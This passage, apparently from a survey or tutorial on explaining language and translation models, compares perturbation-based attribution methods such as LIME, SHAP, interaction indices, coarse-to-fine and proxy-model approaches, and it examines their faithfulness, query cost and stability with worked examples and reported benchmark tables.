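A narrow kernel makes LIME behave more like leave-one-out, and a very wide one completely hides the difference between the two sentences. At the default width the scores differ, but a reader who sees 0.28 in one explanation and 0.52 in another will probably conclude that the second cue is stronger, when the sentences actually differ in how their cues combine.

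Mardaoui and Garreau reach a favourable conclusion about LIME. They prove that it gives large scores to the words that a simple rule depends on and small scores to the rest. One of their rules returns 1 if a review contains "food", or if it contains both "about" and "everything". For a long review and a wide kernel, their formulas give "food" a score of roughly 0.7 and the other two words roughly 0.2 each. LIME usefully identifies the right three words, but a reader can't tell from the scores that "about" counts only together with "everything".

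### The surrogate's error as a warning

LIME's linear fit comes with an error, and the error is informative. The usual summary is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_k \big(u(z^{(k)}) - \hat u(z^{(k)})\big)^2}{\sum_k \big(u(z^{(k)}) - \bar u\big)^2},$$

where $\hat u$ is the surrogate's prediction and $\bar u$ the average of the recorded values. It equals 1 for a perfect fit and 0 for a surrogate that does no better than always predicting the average. The equally weighted fits to the two French examples both have an $R^2$ of 0.67. For the idealized double negative it is 0, so the zero scores for "never" and "fails" come with a clear warning that the surrogate has explained nothing.

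The direction of the fit's error on the original sentence is more informative, because it suggests how the cues interact. A prediction that is too high suggests redundant cues, and one that is too low suggests cues that work only together. For "My sister Maria", the fit predicts 1.1, an impossible probability, when the true value is 0.9. For "Anna and Maria", it predicts 0.7, which is too low. This check needs no extra model runs, because the user already has the original output.

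A low $R^2$ is a good reason to distrust the scores, but a high one is less reassuring. $R^2$ averages over the altered inputs, most of which are far from the original sentence, so the surrogate can fit them well and still be wrong about the effect of changing one word in the original.

### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a more general limit for every method that satisfies completeness and linearity. Completeness is another name for the efficiency requirement, with the total measured from the model's average output over a baseline distribution. Linearity means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature's score depends only on its own function. The theorem covers SHAP and integrated gradients but not LIME or plain gradients.

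The user in their setup wants to know how the model behaves when one feature changes slightly, for example whether the output rises or falls. The user sees only the attribution scores and must choose between two possible behaviours. Specificity is the probability of a correct answer when the first behaviour is the true one, and sensitivity is the same for the second, each taken for the worst-case model. The theorem states that

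$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1.$$

A coin toss achieves 0.5 + 0.5, and always giving the same answer achieves 1 + 0. In this sense, the scores are no better than guessing. The theorem shows only that they offer no guarantee, not that they are wrong half the time on real models.

For a model with a single numerical feature, completeness requires the score to equal the output at the current input minus the average output. A second function can have the same output at that input and the same average, but fall near the input where the first rises. Both functions get the same score, but the answer to the user's question is reversed. This requires a model class that contains both functions, as ordinary neural networks do. For linear models, the scores give the right answer.

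Worst cases can be rare, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at typical ones. For a simple family of random polynomials, they prove that the sign of the score gives the wrong direction between 25% and 50% of the time. They also trained networks on five tabular and three image datasets and tested whether the scores could show if increasing a feature would raise the output, and if the model was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did on the images. These results are weak evidence about LIME on text, because this version of LIME added small random noise to numbers instead of deleting words.

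The theorem assumes continuous inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues say that the proof would extend to discrete features with more than a few values, which still leaves out words that are either present or absent. For Shapley values, a similar argument covers these words directly. The Shapley formula gives the effect of removing one word from the complete sentence a weight of only $1/d$. For a twenty-word sentence, 95% of the weight falls on sentences that lack other words too. If nothing restricts the model's behaviour on those sentences, the user can't infer from a word's Shapley value what deleting that word from the actual sentence would do. The two French examples are the smallest case of this.

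*Shapley in Context* (2026) argues that single-word Shapley values reliably explain language models on financial text because they satisfy a set of axioms centred on monotonicity. The French examples don't contradict this, since adding a feminine cue never lowers the probability of a feminine ending in either sentence, and the scores are correctly positive. But even scores with the right sign may not show whether one change is enough.

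Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and testing it with direct queries. To find out whether a feature affects the model's output, the user tries many values of that feature and checks whether the output changes. If there is a limit on how fast the output can change, the chance of missing a real effect shrinks exponentially with the number of queries. For translation, the question is often narrower. Testing whether "contentes" depends on "Maria" being a woman's name takes one more query, with "Marc" in place of "Maria".

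Another option is to score groups of features. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves its own impossibility result for correlated features and a positive result for grouped attributions. It also describes Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem as applying to complex functions with many linear pieces, which seems unfair because their counterexamples are quite simple.

### Scoring words together

Interaction methods keep a score for each word and add scores for pairs or larger sets. For two units $i$ and $j$, the basic quantity is how much their joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects:

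$$\Delta_{ij}(S) = u(S \cup \{i,j\}) - u(S \cup \{i\}) - u(S \cup \{j\}) + u(S).$$

This difference is $0.9 - 0.9 - 0.9 + 0.1 = -0.8$ for "My sister Maria" and $0.9 - 0.1 - 0.1 + 0.1 = +0.8$ for "Anna and Maria". *IMPACT-VLA* (2026), which applies the same difference to robot control, interprets a positive value as a sign that two inputs complement each other. A negative value can mean that the inputs are redundant or that one suppresses the other.

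In a longer sentence the difference depends on which other words are present. The Shapley interaction index averages it over all sets of other words:

$$I_{ij} = \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i,j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-2)!}{(d-1)!}\,\Delta_{ij}(S).$$

The Banzhaf interaction index weights all the sets equally instead. Sarpong and Commey's survey includes a third version, the Shapley–Taylor index, which generalizes the Shapley value to sets up to a chosen size. With pairs as the largest sets, it gives "sister" and "Maria" 0.8 each and their pair −0.8. In the other sentence, "Anna" and "Maria" get 0 each and their pair gets 0.8. The scores for each sentence add up to the full change of 0.8, and a reader can see which sentence has the spare cue.

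The difficulty is the number of scores. A sentence of twenty words has 190 pairs and 1,140 triples, for every output word. SPEX, which stands for "spectral explainer", avoids listing them all by assuming that only a few matter. It writes the target function as a Fourier sum,

$$u(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq D} (-1)^{|S \cap T|} F(T),$$

with one coefficient $F(T)$ for each set of words $T$. In both French examples, the coefficient for each single cue is −0.2. The pair's coefficient is −0.2 when either cue suffices and +0.2 when the ending requires both.

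SPEX finds the large coefficients by masking words in patterns taken from an error-correcting code, which lets a receiver recover a message from a noisy signal. Each important set of words produces its own pattern of pluses and minuses in the model's answers, and a decoding algorithm identifies the set from that pattern. This lets SPEX handle inputs of about a thousand units, whereas methods that list every interaction can handle only about twenty.

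Kang and colleagues measured how well several methods predicted a model's output on 10,000 randomly masked versions of each input. They used a classifier for film reviews and a small Llama model for two question-answering tasks, DROP (where the units are words) and HotpotQA (where they are sentences). The table shows the average $R^2$. "Pairs" is a regression on single units and all pairs of units, and they could run it only on shorter inputs.

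| Task and number of units | SHAP | LIME | Pairs | SPEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 8–15 | 0.62 | 0.83 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Film reviews, 32–63 | −0.25 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Film reviews, 256–511 | −6.77 | 0.62 | – | 0.76 |
| DROP, 32–63 | −0.07 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| HotpotQA, 8–15 | −1.09 | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| HotpotQA, 32–63 | 0.13 | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.57 |

SHAP's negative values mean that its predictions were worse than a constant. The comparison is somewhat unfair to SHAP because, as Kang and colleagues note, Shapley values are only guaranteed to add up to the output. LIME is a better baseline, and SPEX beat it in every row. On inputs of 32 to 63 units, though, pairwise interactions alone accounted for most of the improvement. Even SPEX left much of the question-answering model's behaviour unexplained.

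This test also measures accuracy far from the original input. A random mask hides each unit with probability one half, so a long text almost always loses close to half its words. For the Llama model, Kang and colleagues replaced the hidden words with unknown-word tokens. In Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh's tests, the same replacement made nearly every review out-of-distribution for the instruction-tuned model. Some of the interactions may therefore describe how the model responds to masked text.

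On HotpotQA, SPEX also recovered more of the sentences that annotators had marked as necessary for answering the questions than other interaction methods did. This is evidence of plausibility but only weak evidence about interactions, because the annotators did not record how the marked sentences combine, as *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) points out.

Kang and colleagues made a more direct check using a trick version of the trolley problem, in which the trolley is heading away from the people on the track. A Llama model answered correctly in only 11.8% of attempts. SPEX gave negative scores to many words in the last sentence, an irrelevant remark about not having stretched, and found an interaction among "you", "haven't" and "yet". When Kang and colleagues deleted the sentence, accuracy rose to 20.8%. This supports SPEX, but it is a single example. It also doesn't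 show that the interaction mattered, because the negative scores of the separate words pointed to the same sentence.

### Few interactions can still be strong

Even if only a few interactions matter, as SPEX assumes, they can have a large effect that single-word scores miss. LIME did fairly well on short film reviews, with an $R^2$ of 0.83. But on reviews of 128 to 255 words, LIME reached only 0.63, while SPEX reached 0.82 with about 114 coefficients on average, fewer than the number of words. LIME also had some of its lowest values on the short HotpotQA inputs, which have at most 15 sentences.

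*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) offers better support for single-word scores, finding that important interactions are usually hierarchical. When a set of words has one of the largest coefficients, more than 80% of the sets made by dropping one word from it do too. The words in an important interaction therefore also tend to matter on their own, so single-word scores will often identify the right words even when they can't show how those words combine.

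ProxySPEX uses this pattern to match SPEX with about a tenth of the queries. It fits an ensemble of decision trees to the model's outputs on masked inputs and reads the interactions off the trees. About 200 coefficients were enough to keep the trees' accuracy. ProxySPEX predicted the outputs roughly 15% to 25% better than a sparse linear model, which stopped improving as the number of queries grew. Single scores can also miss influential words, since removing the words ProxySPEX selected changed the output over 20% more than removing those the linear model selected.

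Butler and colleagues acknowledge that the trees do worse on interactions without this hierarchy. The idealized double negative is such an interaction, because in Fourier terms "never" and "fails" have a joint effect of 0.4 but individual effects of zero. They also acknowledge that interactions are harder to read than single scores.

Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, object that ProxySPEX returns the interactions of the trees, which may differ from those of the model. Their method, ProxySHAP, uses the trees' errors to estimate the difference and adds it back. It had lower error than ProxySPEX across 54 datasets, but the correction becomes noisier as the sets grow, and they recommend it mainly for inputs with fewer than 30 units. These tests measure error as distance from the exact interaction index, so they show that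 ProxySHAP computes the index well but don't test whether the index is a good explanation.

Neither Kang and colleagues nor Butler and colleagues tested translation. A user who already suspects two cues doesn't need the full search. Translating the sentence with both cues, with each one alone, and with neither gives the four values needed for $\Delta_{ij}$. Using fluent replacements, like those used for "sister" and "Maria", avoids masked text. A search like SPEX is more useful for finding pairs that nobody thought to test.

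## Long inputs and the cost of queries

A sentence of 30 words has $2^{30}$ subsets, about 1.07 billion, and computing exact Shapley values requires evaluating the target function on each one. At one query per second, explaining one translation would take 34 years. An article of 30 sentences requires as many queries if each sentence is one unit. A query takes one pass through the network if the model returns probabilities for a fixed output, but if it returns only text, each query requires generating a complete new output, which a commercial service will charge for.

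Leave-one-out needs only 31 queries for the same sentence, but it misses redundant cues. Most practical methods fall somewhere in between, saving queries by scoring larger pieces of text, ignoring interactions between distant words, removing only a few units at a time, or assuming that most units have no effect. Each of these shortcuts relies on an assumption about the model, and when that assumption is false, the scores can be wrong without any visible sign.

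### From sentences to words

Monteiro Paes and colleagues combine their target functions with a method called MExGen, which starts with coarse units and refines only some of them.

1. It splits the input into sentences and scores each one.
2. It rescales the scores to lie between −1 and 1 and selects sentences whose score, ignoring its sign, exceeds a threshold. In the summarization experiments, the threshold was between 0.3 and 0.5, and the method selected at most three sentences.
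3. It splits the selected sentences into phrases of at most ten words, using a parser that identifies their grammatical structure. The other sentences stay whole.
4. It scores this mixture of phrases and sentences again.

For question answering, where the inputs were single paragraphs, the method split only the top sentence, and split it directly into words.

For an article of 30 sentences with 20 words each, a method that needs ten queries per unit takes 6,000 queries to score every word. Scoring whole sentences takes 300. If three sentences are then split into four phrases each, the second round scores 39 units (27 sentences and 12 phrases) and takes 390 queries, for a total of 690.

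The saving assumes that a sentence with an important word will get a high score. Suppose an article says "My sister Maria is a surgeon" in its third sentence and "She trained in Lyon" in its ninth, and its last sentence begins "The surgeon", which the model translates as the feminine "La chirurgienne". If either the third or the ninth sentence is removed, the other still shows that the surgeon is a woman. Leave-one-out therefore gives both sentences zero in the first round, and "sister", "Maria" and "She" never get scores of their own. A sentence can also score zero because one of its words raises the target function and another lowers it by the same amount.

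Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024) tested a version of this assumption in *AttriBoT*. They used a Llama model with 70 billion parameters to answer HotpotQA questions, which require finding the relevant facts among several paragraphs. The effect of removing a whole paragraph correlated at 0.97 with the summed effects of removing its sentences one at a time. This is encouraging, but many HotpotQA paragraphs are distractors, and the two measures agree easily on those because both are near zero. The test also compares sentences only within a paragraph, so it can't detect when two paragraphs state the same fact.

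Their own coarse-to-fine method goes further than MExGen by deleting the low-scoring paragraphs before scoring the remaining sentences. If a deleted paragraph repeated a fact stated in one of those sentences, that sentence will look essential. Its score is correct for the shortened text, but the model gave its original answer from the full text.

### PartitionSHAP's tree

PartitionSHAP, the default method for text in the SHAP library, chooses its coarse units automatically. It arranges the tokens in a binary tree, in which the whole input splits into two spans, each span splits into two smaller ones, and so on down to single tokens. It then divides the credit from the top down. When a span splits into $L$ and $R$, the share of $L$ is

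$$\tfrac12\big[u(C \cup L) - u(C)\big] + \tfrac12\big[u(C \cup L \cup R) - u(C \cup R)\big],$$

where $C$ is whatever else is present. This is the Shapley value for two players. The method averages it over different choices of $C$, but each span that branched off higher up the tree is either completely present or completely absent. SHAP's documentation says that the cost of an exact calculation therefore grows only with the square of the number of units, provided the tree is balanced. For 32 words, it comes to fewer than 700 queries.

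The method can also stop earlier. According to SHAP's *Partition explainer*, a limited number of queries often leaves credit on spans that the method has not yet split. The documentation describes this as reasonable for text, where it makes sense to credit a contiguous piece. However, all tokens in such a span get the same score, so in "My sister", "My" looks as influential as "sister". SHAP's *Text Data Explanation Benchmarking* demonstrates PartitionSHAP on an English-to-Spanish translation model, where small words like "My" can matter for agreement.

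### Ignoring distant words

Chen, Song and colleagues (2018), in *L-Shapley and C-Shapley*, assume that words far apart hardly interact. Let $N$ be the set of words at most $k$ positions from word $i$, including $i$ itself. The L-Shapley score is the ordinary Shapley value computed as if $N$ were the whole sentence:

$$\hat\phi_i = \frac{1}{|N|} \sum_{T \subseteq N,\; i \in T} \binom{|N|-1}{|T|-1}^{-1} \big[u(T) - u(T \setminus \{i\})\big].$$

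This takes $2^{2k}d$ queries for $d$ words. With two neighbours on each side, a sentence of 30 words needs 480.

They prove that the expected error is at most $4\varepsilon$ if word $i$ is almost independent of the distant words given any selection of the nearby ones, whether or not the output is also known. Here $\varepsilon$ limits how much dependence remains. Grammatical agreement can violate this condition, since a pronoun can depend on a name many words earlier. The theorem also concerns conditional probabilities, whereas their experiments replaced the absent words with padding.

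In those experiments, Chen and colleagues had enough queries for only one neighbour on each side. L-Shapley did best of the methods they compared on a simple film-review classifier but poorly on a recurrent network that sorted questions and answers by topic. They suggest that this network relied on longer sequences of words. Their other method, C-Shapley, did much better on the recurrent network with the same number of queries. It considers only unbroken runs of words, here up to four, so it avoids fragments such as "It not heartwarming".

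MExGen's version of L-Shapley changes the same neighbourhood in a very different text. In the original formula, all words outside $N$ are absent, while Monteiro Paes and colleagues leave them in place:

$$a_i = \sum_{A} \frac{u(D \setminus A) - u\big(D \setminus (A \cup \{i\})\big)}{Z_{|A|}}.$$

Here $A$ runs over all sets of at most $K$ neighbours within $M$ positions of unit $i$, including the empty set, and $Z_{|A|}$ is the number of such sets with the same size as $A$. With both $M$ and $K$ set to 2, the method never removes more than three units at once. Neighbouring units share many queries, so 30 units need about 250 in total.

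### Removing only a few units

C-LIME, MExGen's variant of LIME, also keeps most of the text intact, but the units it removes together can be anywhere. It fits the usual linear surrogate:

$$\min_w \sum_{k=1}^{n} \pi(z^{(k)}) \Big(u(z^{(k)}) - \sum_{i=1}^{d} w_i z_i^{(k)}\Big)^2 + \lambda R(w).$$

The coefficients $w_i$ are the scores, and $R$ is an optional penalty, which the experiments omitted. The number of altered inputs $n$ is ten times the number of units, so 30 units require 300 altered inputs, whereas LIME by default uses thousands regardless of length. Each altered input is missing at most three units. The weights $\pi$ give the same total importance to each group of inputs, grouped by whether they are missing zero, one, two or three units.

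This restriction makes C-LIME much more local than LIME. In the twenty-word sentence used earlier to compare kernel widths, only two cues matter. With enough samples and a constant term in the fit, C-LIME gives each cue about 0.06 if either cue suffices and 0.74 if the ending requires both. These scores are much closer to those of leave-one-out (0 and 0.8) than to those of LIME at its default width (0.28 and 0.52). C-LIME is therefore good for predicting the effects of small edits but poor for finding a cue that has several backups.

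A sentence with two distant cues shows how far these methods can differ. Suppose the source is "'I am happy,' said Maria with a smile as she left", and the French begins "Je suis contente". The prefix "Je suis" says nothing about gender, so the model has to get the feminine ending from "Maria" or "she", which are five words apart. The target function is again the feminine form's share of the combined probability of the two forms. It is 0.9 if at least one cue remains and 0.1 if neither does, and no other word affects it. (These values are invented.)

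| Method | Score of "Maria" and of "she" |
|---|---|
| Exact Shapley value | 0.40 |
| PartitionSHAP with unlimited queries | 0.40 |
| L-Shapley as first published, two neighbours each side | 0.80 |
| L-Shapley as in MExGen, same neighbourhood | 0 |
| C-LIME with many samples | 0.11 |
| Leave-one-out | 0 |

The original L-Shapley always leaves out "she" when it scores "Maria", so "Maria" gets credit for the full change of 0.8. "She" gets the same credit, and the two scores add up to twice the total change. MExGen's version always keeps "she" when it scores "Maria", so "Maria" appears to have no effect. Extending the neighbourhood to five positions would fix the second result, but the user would have to know beforehand how far to extend it.

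### Assuming that few units matter

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, use even fewer queries than leave-one-out. In one example, they explain an answer about the weather in Antarctica with 32 altered versions of a text of 98 sentences. Each version keeps a random half of the sentences on average. An ordinary linear regression with 98 unknown coefficients and 32 measurements has infinitely many perfect solutions, so they add a penalty that favours coefficients of zero, a method known as LASSO:

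$$\min_{b,w} \frac1n \sum_{k=1}^{n} \Big(\log\frac{p_k}{1-p_k} - b - \sum_{i=1}^{d} w_i z_i^{(k)}\Big)^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{d} |w_i|.$$

Here $p_k$ is the probability of the original response, or of a selected statement in it, given the $k$-th altered text. ContextCite predicts log odds because a linear function has no limits, whereas probabilities must lie between 0 and 1. *SPEX*, discussed in the previous section, assumes that few interactions matter, while ContextCite assumes that few sentences matter and that their effects add up on the log-odds scale. In the Antarctica example, two sentences account for nearly all of the answer, and the effect of removing both is about the sum of the effects of removing each alone.

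To support the assumption that each generated statement depends on only a few input sentences, Cohen-Wang and colleagues counted the "relevant" sentences for statements that a Llama model generated in summarization and question answering. A sentence is relevant if excluding it changes the statement's probability by at least a factor of two. The number was usually small, even for long texts. But two sentences that state the same fact can both count as irrelevant, because excluding either one leaves the other. The count may therefore be too low when several input sentences support the same statement.

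The random halving itself handles such pairs better than leave-one-out does. Any two given sentences are both missing from about eight of the 32 altered texts, so the regression may reveal that the response depends on them. However, the scores describe the model's behavior on heavily shortened texts, as LIME's do.

*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) applies the same regression to single tokens. For translation, the sparsity assumption is plausible for one output word but not for a whole sentence, since most source words affect some part of the translation. Fitting a separate regression for each output word, as SOCRAT does, would be better and requires no extra queries under teacher forcing.

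### How the explainers compare

Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared three versions of MExGen with PartitionSHAP on the XSUM and SQuAD examples described earlier and on 100 articles from CNN/Daily Mail (CNN/DM). They drew deletion curves until 20% of the tokens were removed. The curves show the *drop* in the target function, so a larger area under the curve is better here.

| Data and model | Leave-one-out | L-Shapley | C-LIME | PartitionSHAP |
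|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSUM, DistilBart | 14.1 | 14.7 | 14.7 | 10.7 |
| XSUM, Flan-UL2 | 18.4 | 21.2 | 21.3 | 20.0 |
| CNN/DM, DistilBart | 13.2 | 14.7 | 13.5 | 9.7 |
| CNN/DM, Flan-UL2 | 28.3 | 30.8 | 31.7 | 30.7 |
| SQuAD, Flan-T5-Large | 59.9 | 59.9 | 61.2 | 59.4 |

In the table, L-Shapley ties with C-LIME on XSUM with DistilBart and beats it by 14.7 to 13.5 on CNN/DM with the same model. These results don't quite support the paper's claim that C-LIME consistently outperforms the other methods across all models and datasets. The paper also gives no error estimates for the areas, so differences as small as 21.3 against 21.2 mean little.

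PartitionSHAP was allowed as many queries as C-LIME or L-Shapley, whichever used more, so the comparison is fair in query count, but it used different units. With DistilBart, even leave-one-out beat it by more than three points with far fewer queries. The grammatical units may therefore explain more of MExGen's lead than the scoring formula does. Comparing C-LIME with Captum's version of LIME gives better evidence about the formula, because both used the same units. On XSUM with DistilBart, C-LIME identified more influential text than Captum's LIME, which had at least as many queries. This favours removing only a few units at a time, although the result comes from a single combination of model and data.

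With DistilBart, C-LIME used roughly ten times as many queries as leave-one-out but was only slightly better at finding the most influential parts of an article, with areas of 14.7 against 14.1 and 13.5 against 13.2. The gap was wider with Flan-UL2, the larger model, where leave-one-out's areas were 11% and 14% smaller than C-LIME's. Flan-UL2 returned only text, so the target function compared new summaries with the original. A single comparison of this kind may be inaccurate, and C-LIME's repeated removals would help average out the errors.

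The closeness does not show that interactions are rare. If a few sentences dominate an article, leave-one-out can rank them correctly and give every redundant cue a score of zero with little effect on the curve. The test also suits methods that make small changes, because it starts with the complete text and removes at most a fifth of it.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues also asked 88 machine-learning practitioners which explanations of XSUM summaries seemed more faithful. The practitioners rated C-LIME above L-Shapley, although the two had equal areas on that data, but not significantly above PartitionSHAP, which had a much smaller area. They also did not significantly prefer explanations with phrases to those with sentences only (56.2% against 43.8%), so many users may not need the second round of queries. These ratings measure plausibility and agree poorly with the deletion curves.

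### Letting a cheaper model answer

Another way to save money is to send the queries to a smaller model, a proxy. The expensive model writes the output $y$ once, and the proxy then computes how probable that same output is for each altered input. For leave-one-out, the score becomes

$$a_i = \log p_{\text{proxy}}(y \mid x) - \log p_{\text{proxy}}(y \mid x_{\neg i}).$$

These scores describe the proxy, and they describe the model it stands in for only if both respond to the removals in the same way, which has to be tested.

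Liu and colleagues tested whether leave-one-out scores from a smaller proxy model could approximate those from the target model. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama model on HotpotQA, scores from an 8-billion-parameter model of the same family had a correlation of 0.94 with the target model's scores. With a 1-billion-parameter proxy, the correlation was still 0.88. Combining proxies with their other shortcuts made computing the scores over 300 times faster.

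One of those shortcuts, which is exact in principle, applies to language models that process text only from left to right. Removing a sentence does not affect the computations for the text before it, so these can be stored and reused. This halves the work in theory and gave a speedup of about 1.6 times in practice. The shortcut would not work for most translation encoders, because they usually process text in both directions, so removing a source word changes the vectors of all the other words.

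Liu and colleagues also report that AttriBoT can match ContextCite's accuracy with far less computation. But they measure accuracy by how well a method recovers the target model's highest leave-one-out scores. ContextCite estimates the average effect of a sentence across random subsets, so part of its measured error comes from defining importance differently.

Question answering is also a task where related models can easily correlate highly, because any competent model needs the sentence that contains the answer. The fast versions of AttriBoT agreed better with the sentences human annotators had marked than with the target model's own scores, which suggests that they capture what the question requires more than what is peculiar to the target model.

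People often ask for an explanation because a model behaves peculiarly. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, for example, trained a translation model to use informal French after "However". A proxy trained on clean data would assign "Tu peux penser" about the same probability with or without "However" in the source. The word would therefore get a score near zero, and the explanation would not reveal the flaw in the model that produced the informal output.

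In *RoPE-LIME*, Picov and Goru (2026) use a proxy from a different model family. OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini writes the output, and the open model Qwen-8B supplies the probabilities for a regression similar to LIME's. They compared RoPE-LIME with gSMILE, an earlier method that sends every altered input to gpt-4o-mini. On 50 multiple-choice questions for which they had labelled the five most influential words, RoPE-LIME had a ROC-AUC of 0.563 and gSMILE 0.431, where 0.5 is chance.

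They conclude that faithful explanations don't require repeated queries to the closed model. The experiment can't establish this, because they never removed the high-scoring words and queried gpt-4o-mini again. Their other test, on HotpotQA, compares scores with human-annotated supporting facts and also omits this check. If the human labels measured faithfulness to gpt-4o-mini, it would be odd for another model's answers to predict them better than gpt-4o-mini's own answers do, so the result is better evidence about plausibility than about faithfulness.

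A proxy is safer when used as a filter. Liu and colleagues also use it to pick a shortlist of sentences, which the target model then scores. When the 8-billion-parameter model kept only ten sentences, the shortlist included 85% of those with exceptionally high scores under the target model. The final scores come from the target model, but any high-scoring sentences the proxy left out are still missing.

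### Training a network to explain

In *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026) try to explain individual outputs without querying the language model. Their method, ESCI, trains one network to distinguish the model's real prompt-response pairs from mismatched ones, then uses it to train a second network that selects the prompt sentences most compatible with a chosen response sentence. ESCI learns which sentences tend to go together, and the researchers describe it as observational rather than causal.

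The evidence so far does not justify replacing queries with it. Rezaee and colleagues tested it on short biographies that Llama-3.1-8B wrote from lists of facts. They gave the model only the selected facts, then only the remaining ones, and measured how much better the selected facts preserved the target sentence. The table shows this difference on three measures (higher is better).

| Method | Entailment | Embedding similarity | Log-likelihood |
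|---|---|---|---|
| ESCI | 0.108 | 0.023 | 0.124 |
| Matching similar strings | 0.060 | 0.240 | 0.725 |
| LIME using only text | 0.131 | 0.301 | 0.421 |

LIME beat ESCI on all three measures, and did so again with Gemma-2-9B. A simple search for matching strings also beat ESCI by a wide margin on two of the measures. Rezaee and colleagues attribute those two results to copied wording and treat entailment as the main standard, but ESCI does not lead on entailment either.

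How many queries ESCI saves also depends on the method it is compared with. Training ESCI takes 20,000 queries, while the paper's version of LIME uses 1,000 per prompt, so ESCI breaks even after 20 prompts. The paper's prompts have about 15 sentences, so C-LIME's rule of ten queries per unit would give about 150 per prompt, and ESCI would break even after about 133 prompts. Leave-one-out needs about 16 queries per prompt, so ESCI would break even with it after about 1,250 prompts.

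## Whether the scores stay the same

Most perturbation methods are noisier with fewer queries because they average over fewer altered inputs. But sampling is only one of four reasons two explanations of the same translation can disagree, and each needs a different measure.

| What varies | What stays the same | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| The random choice of altered inputs | Model, input and explained output | Standard error of each score |
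| A small edit to the input | Model | Local Lipschitz ratio |
| The output, when the model samples its tokens | Model and input | Spread of the scores over repeated outputs |
| The model, after retraining | Input | Rank correlation or Jaccard overlap |

The Jaccard overlap compares the sets of top-scoring words, $A$ and $B$, from two explanations:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

If one explanation's top three words are "sister", "Maria" and "happy", and the other's are "sister", "Maria" and "is", they share two of the four distinct words, so the overlap is 0.5.

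Rank correlation uses the whole ranking, including words with scores near zero, whose order is often accidental. Patel, Zhou and Fanti (2025) found this problem in *MaxShapley* when dividing credit among the web sources used in an AI search answer. Irrelevant sources got tiny scores but were still ranked separately. Setting every score below 0.05 to zero raised one of the paper's rank correlations by 0.113.

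### Noise from the choice of altered inputs

Instead of averaging a word's marginal effect over all orders of arrival, a sampling method for Shapley values averages over $n$ random ones. If the marginal effect has a standard deviation of $\sigma$ across orders, the standard error of the score is

$$\text{SE} = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

With $\sigma = 0.3$ and 100 orders, each score has a standard error of 0.03, so a run can't reliably rank two words whose scores differ by 0.02. If the errors in the two scores are independent, the difference has a standard error of 0.042, and about a third of runs would put the words in the wrong order. Reducing that standard error to 0.01, half the difference, would take 1,800 orders.

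The scores vary more when cues are redundant. In "My sister Maria is happy", whichever of "sister" and "Maria" is added first gets 0.8 and the other gets 0, although their exact scores are both 0.4. Because a higher score for one means a lower score for the other, the difference between them still has a standard error of 0.08 after 100 orders. A user who sees 0.44 for "sister" and 0.36 for "Maria" might wrongly conclude that "sister" matters more.

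One remedy, which Patel and colleagues include as a baseline, is to pair each random order with its reverse. If "sister" comes before "Maria" in one order, it comes after in the other, so every pair of orders gives both cues exactly 0.4. This removes all the sampling noise whenever words interact only two at a time. With three cues, any one of which is enough, the pairing halves the variance compared with the same number of independent orders.

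LIME loses precision in a different way, because it draws altered inputs from a wide distribution and then gives many of them little weight. A standard formula for the effective sample size is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\big(\sum_k \pi_k\big)^2}{\sum_k \pi_k^2},$$

where $\pi_k$ is the weight of the $k$-th altered input. For a sentence of twenty distinct words, 1,000 altered inputs are worth roughly 640 at LIME's default kernel width of 0.25 and roughly 300 at a width of 0.1. So the user who narrows the kernel to get a more local explanation also gets a noisier one. The fix is to draw altered inputs in proportion to their weights in the first place and then count them equally. The scores approach the same values as before, but no query goes to an input that hardly counts.

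Another remedy is to keep the sampling method and report the uncertainty. SOCRAT's Bayesian regression gives an interval for each link, and a method built this way can keep querying until the intervals for the words of interest are narrow enough. For ordinary LIME, the user can resample the collected altered inputs with replacement, refit the regression, and repeat this a few hundred times. The spread of each coefficient across the refits estimates its standard error without any new queries.

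These intervals cover sampling error only. More samples would not bring together the different scores that LIME gives at different kernel widths, for example.

Dehghani, Aslansefat and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Large Language Models with gSMILE*, measured how much scores vary between runs. Their method, gSMILE, is related to LIME, and its target function is the distance between the altered prompt's output and the original output. They explained the prompt "What is the meaning of life?" ten times, using 64 altered prompts each time. The standard deviation of the scores was 0.005 for OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, 0.033 for Claude 2.1 and 0.066 for Llama 3.1. These figures come from one prompt, and they may reflect random decoding as well as the sampling of altered prompts. The variation also matters less when the gaps between scores are large, so a standard deviation of 0.066 is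 harmless if the top word leads by 0.5.

They also varied the number of altered prompts and found that the surrogate's $R^2$ was highest with only 32 prompts for all three models. Overfitting would produce this result, because a regression on few points can fit their noise. A user who chose the sample size by $R^2$ could therefore get one of the noisier explanations.

Leave-one-out avoids this kind of noise, since it draws nothing at random, but it remains exposed to the other three sources of change.

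### Small edits to the input

The local Lipschitz ratio is max-sensitivity with one addition, dividing the change in the scores by the size of the edit:

$$L(x) = \max_{x' \in N(x)} \frac{\|E(x) - E(x')\|}{\text{dist}(x, x')}.$$

$N(x)$ is the set of edits considered, and $E$ gives the scores of the words that both sentences share. For text, the distance might be the number of changed words or the distance between sentence embeddings, and the ratio depends on that choice.

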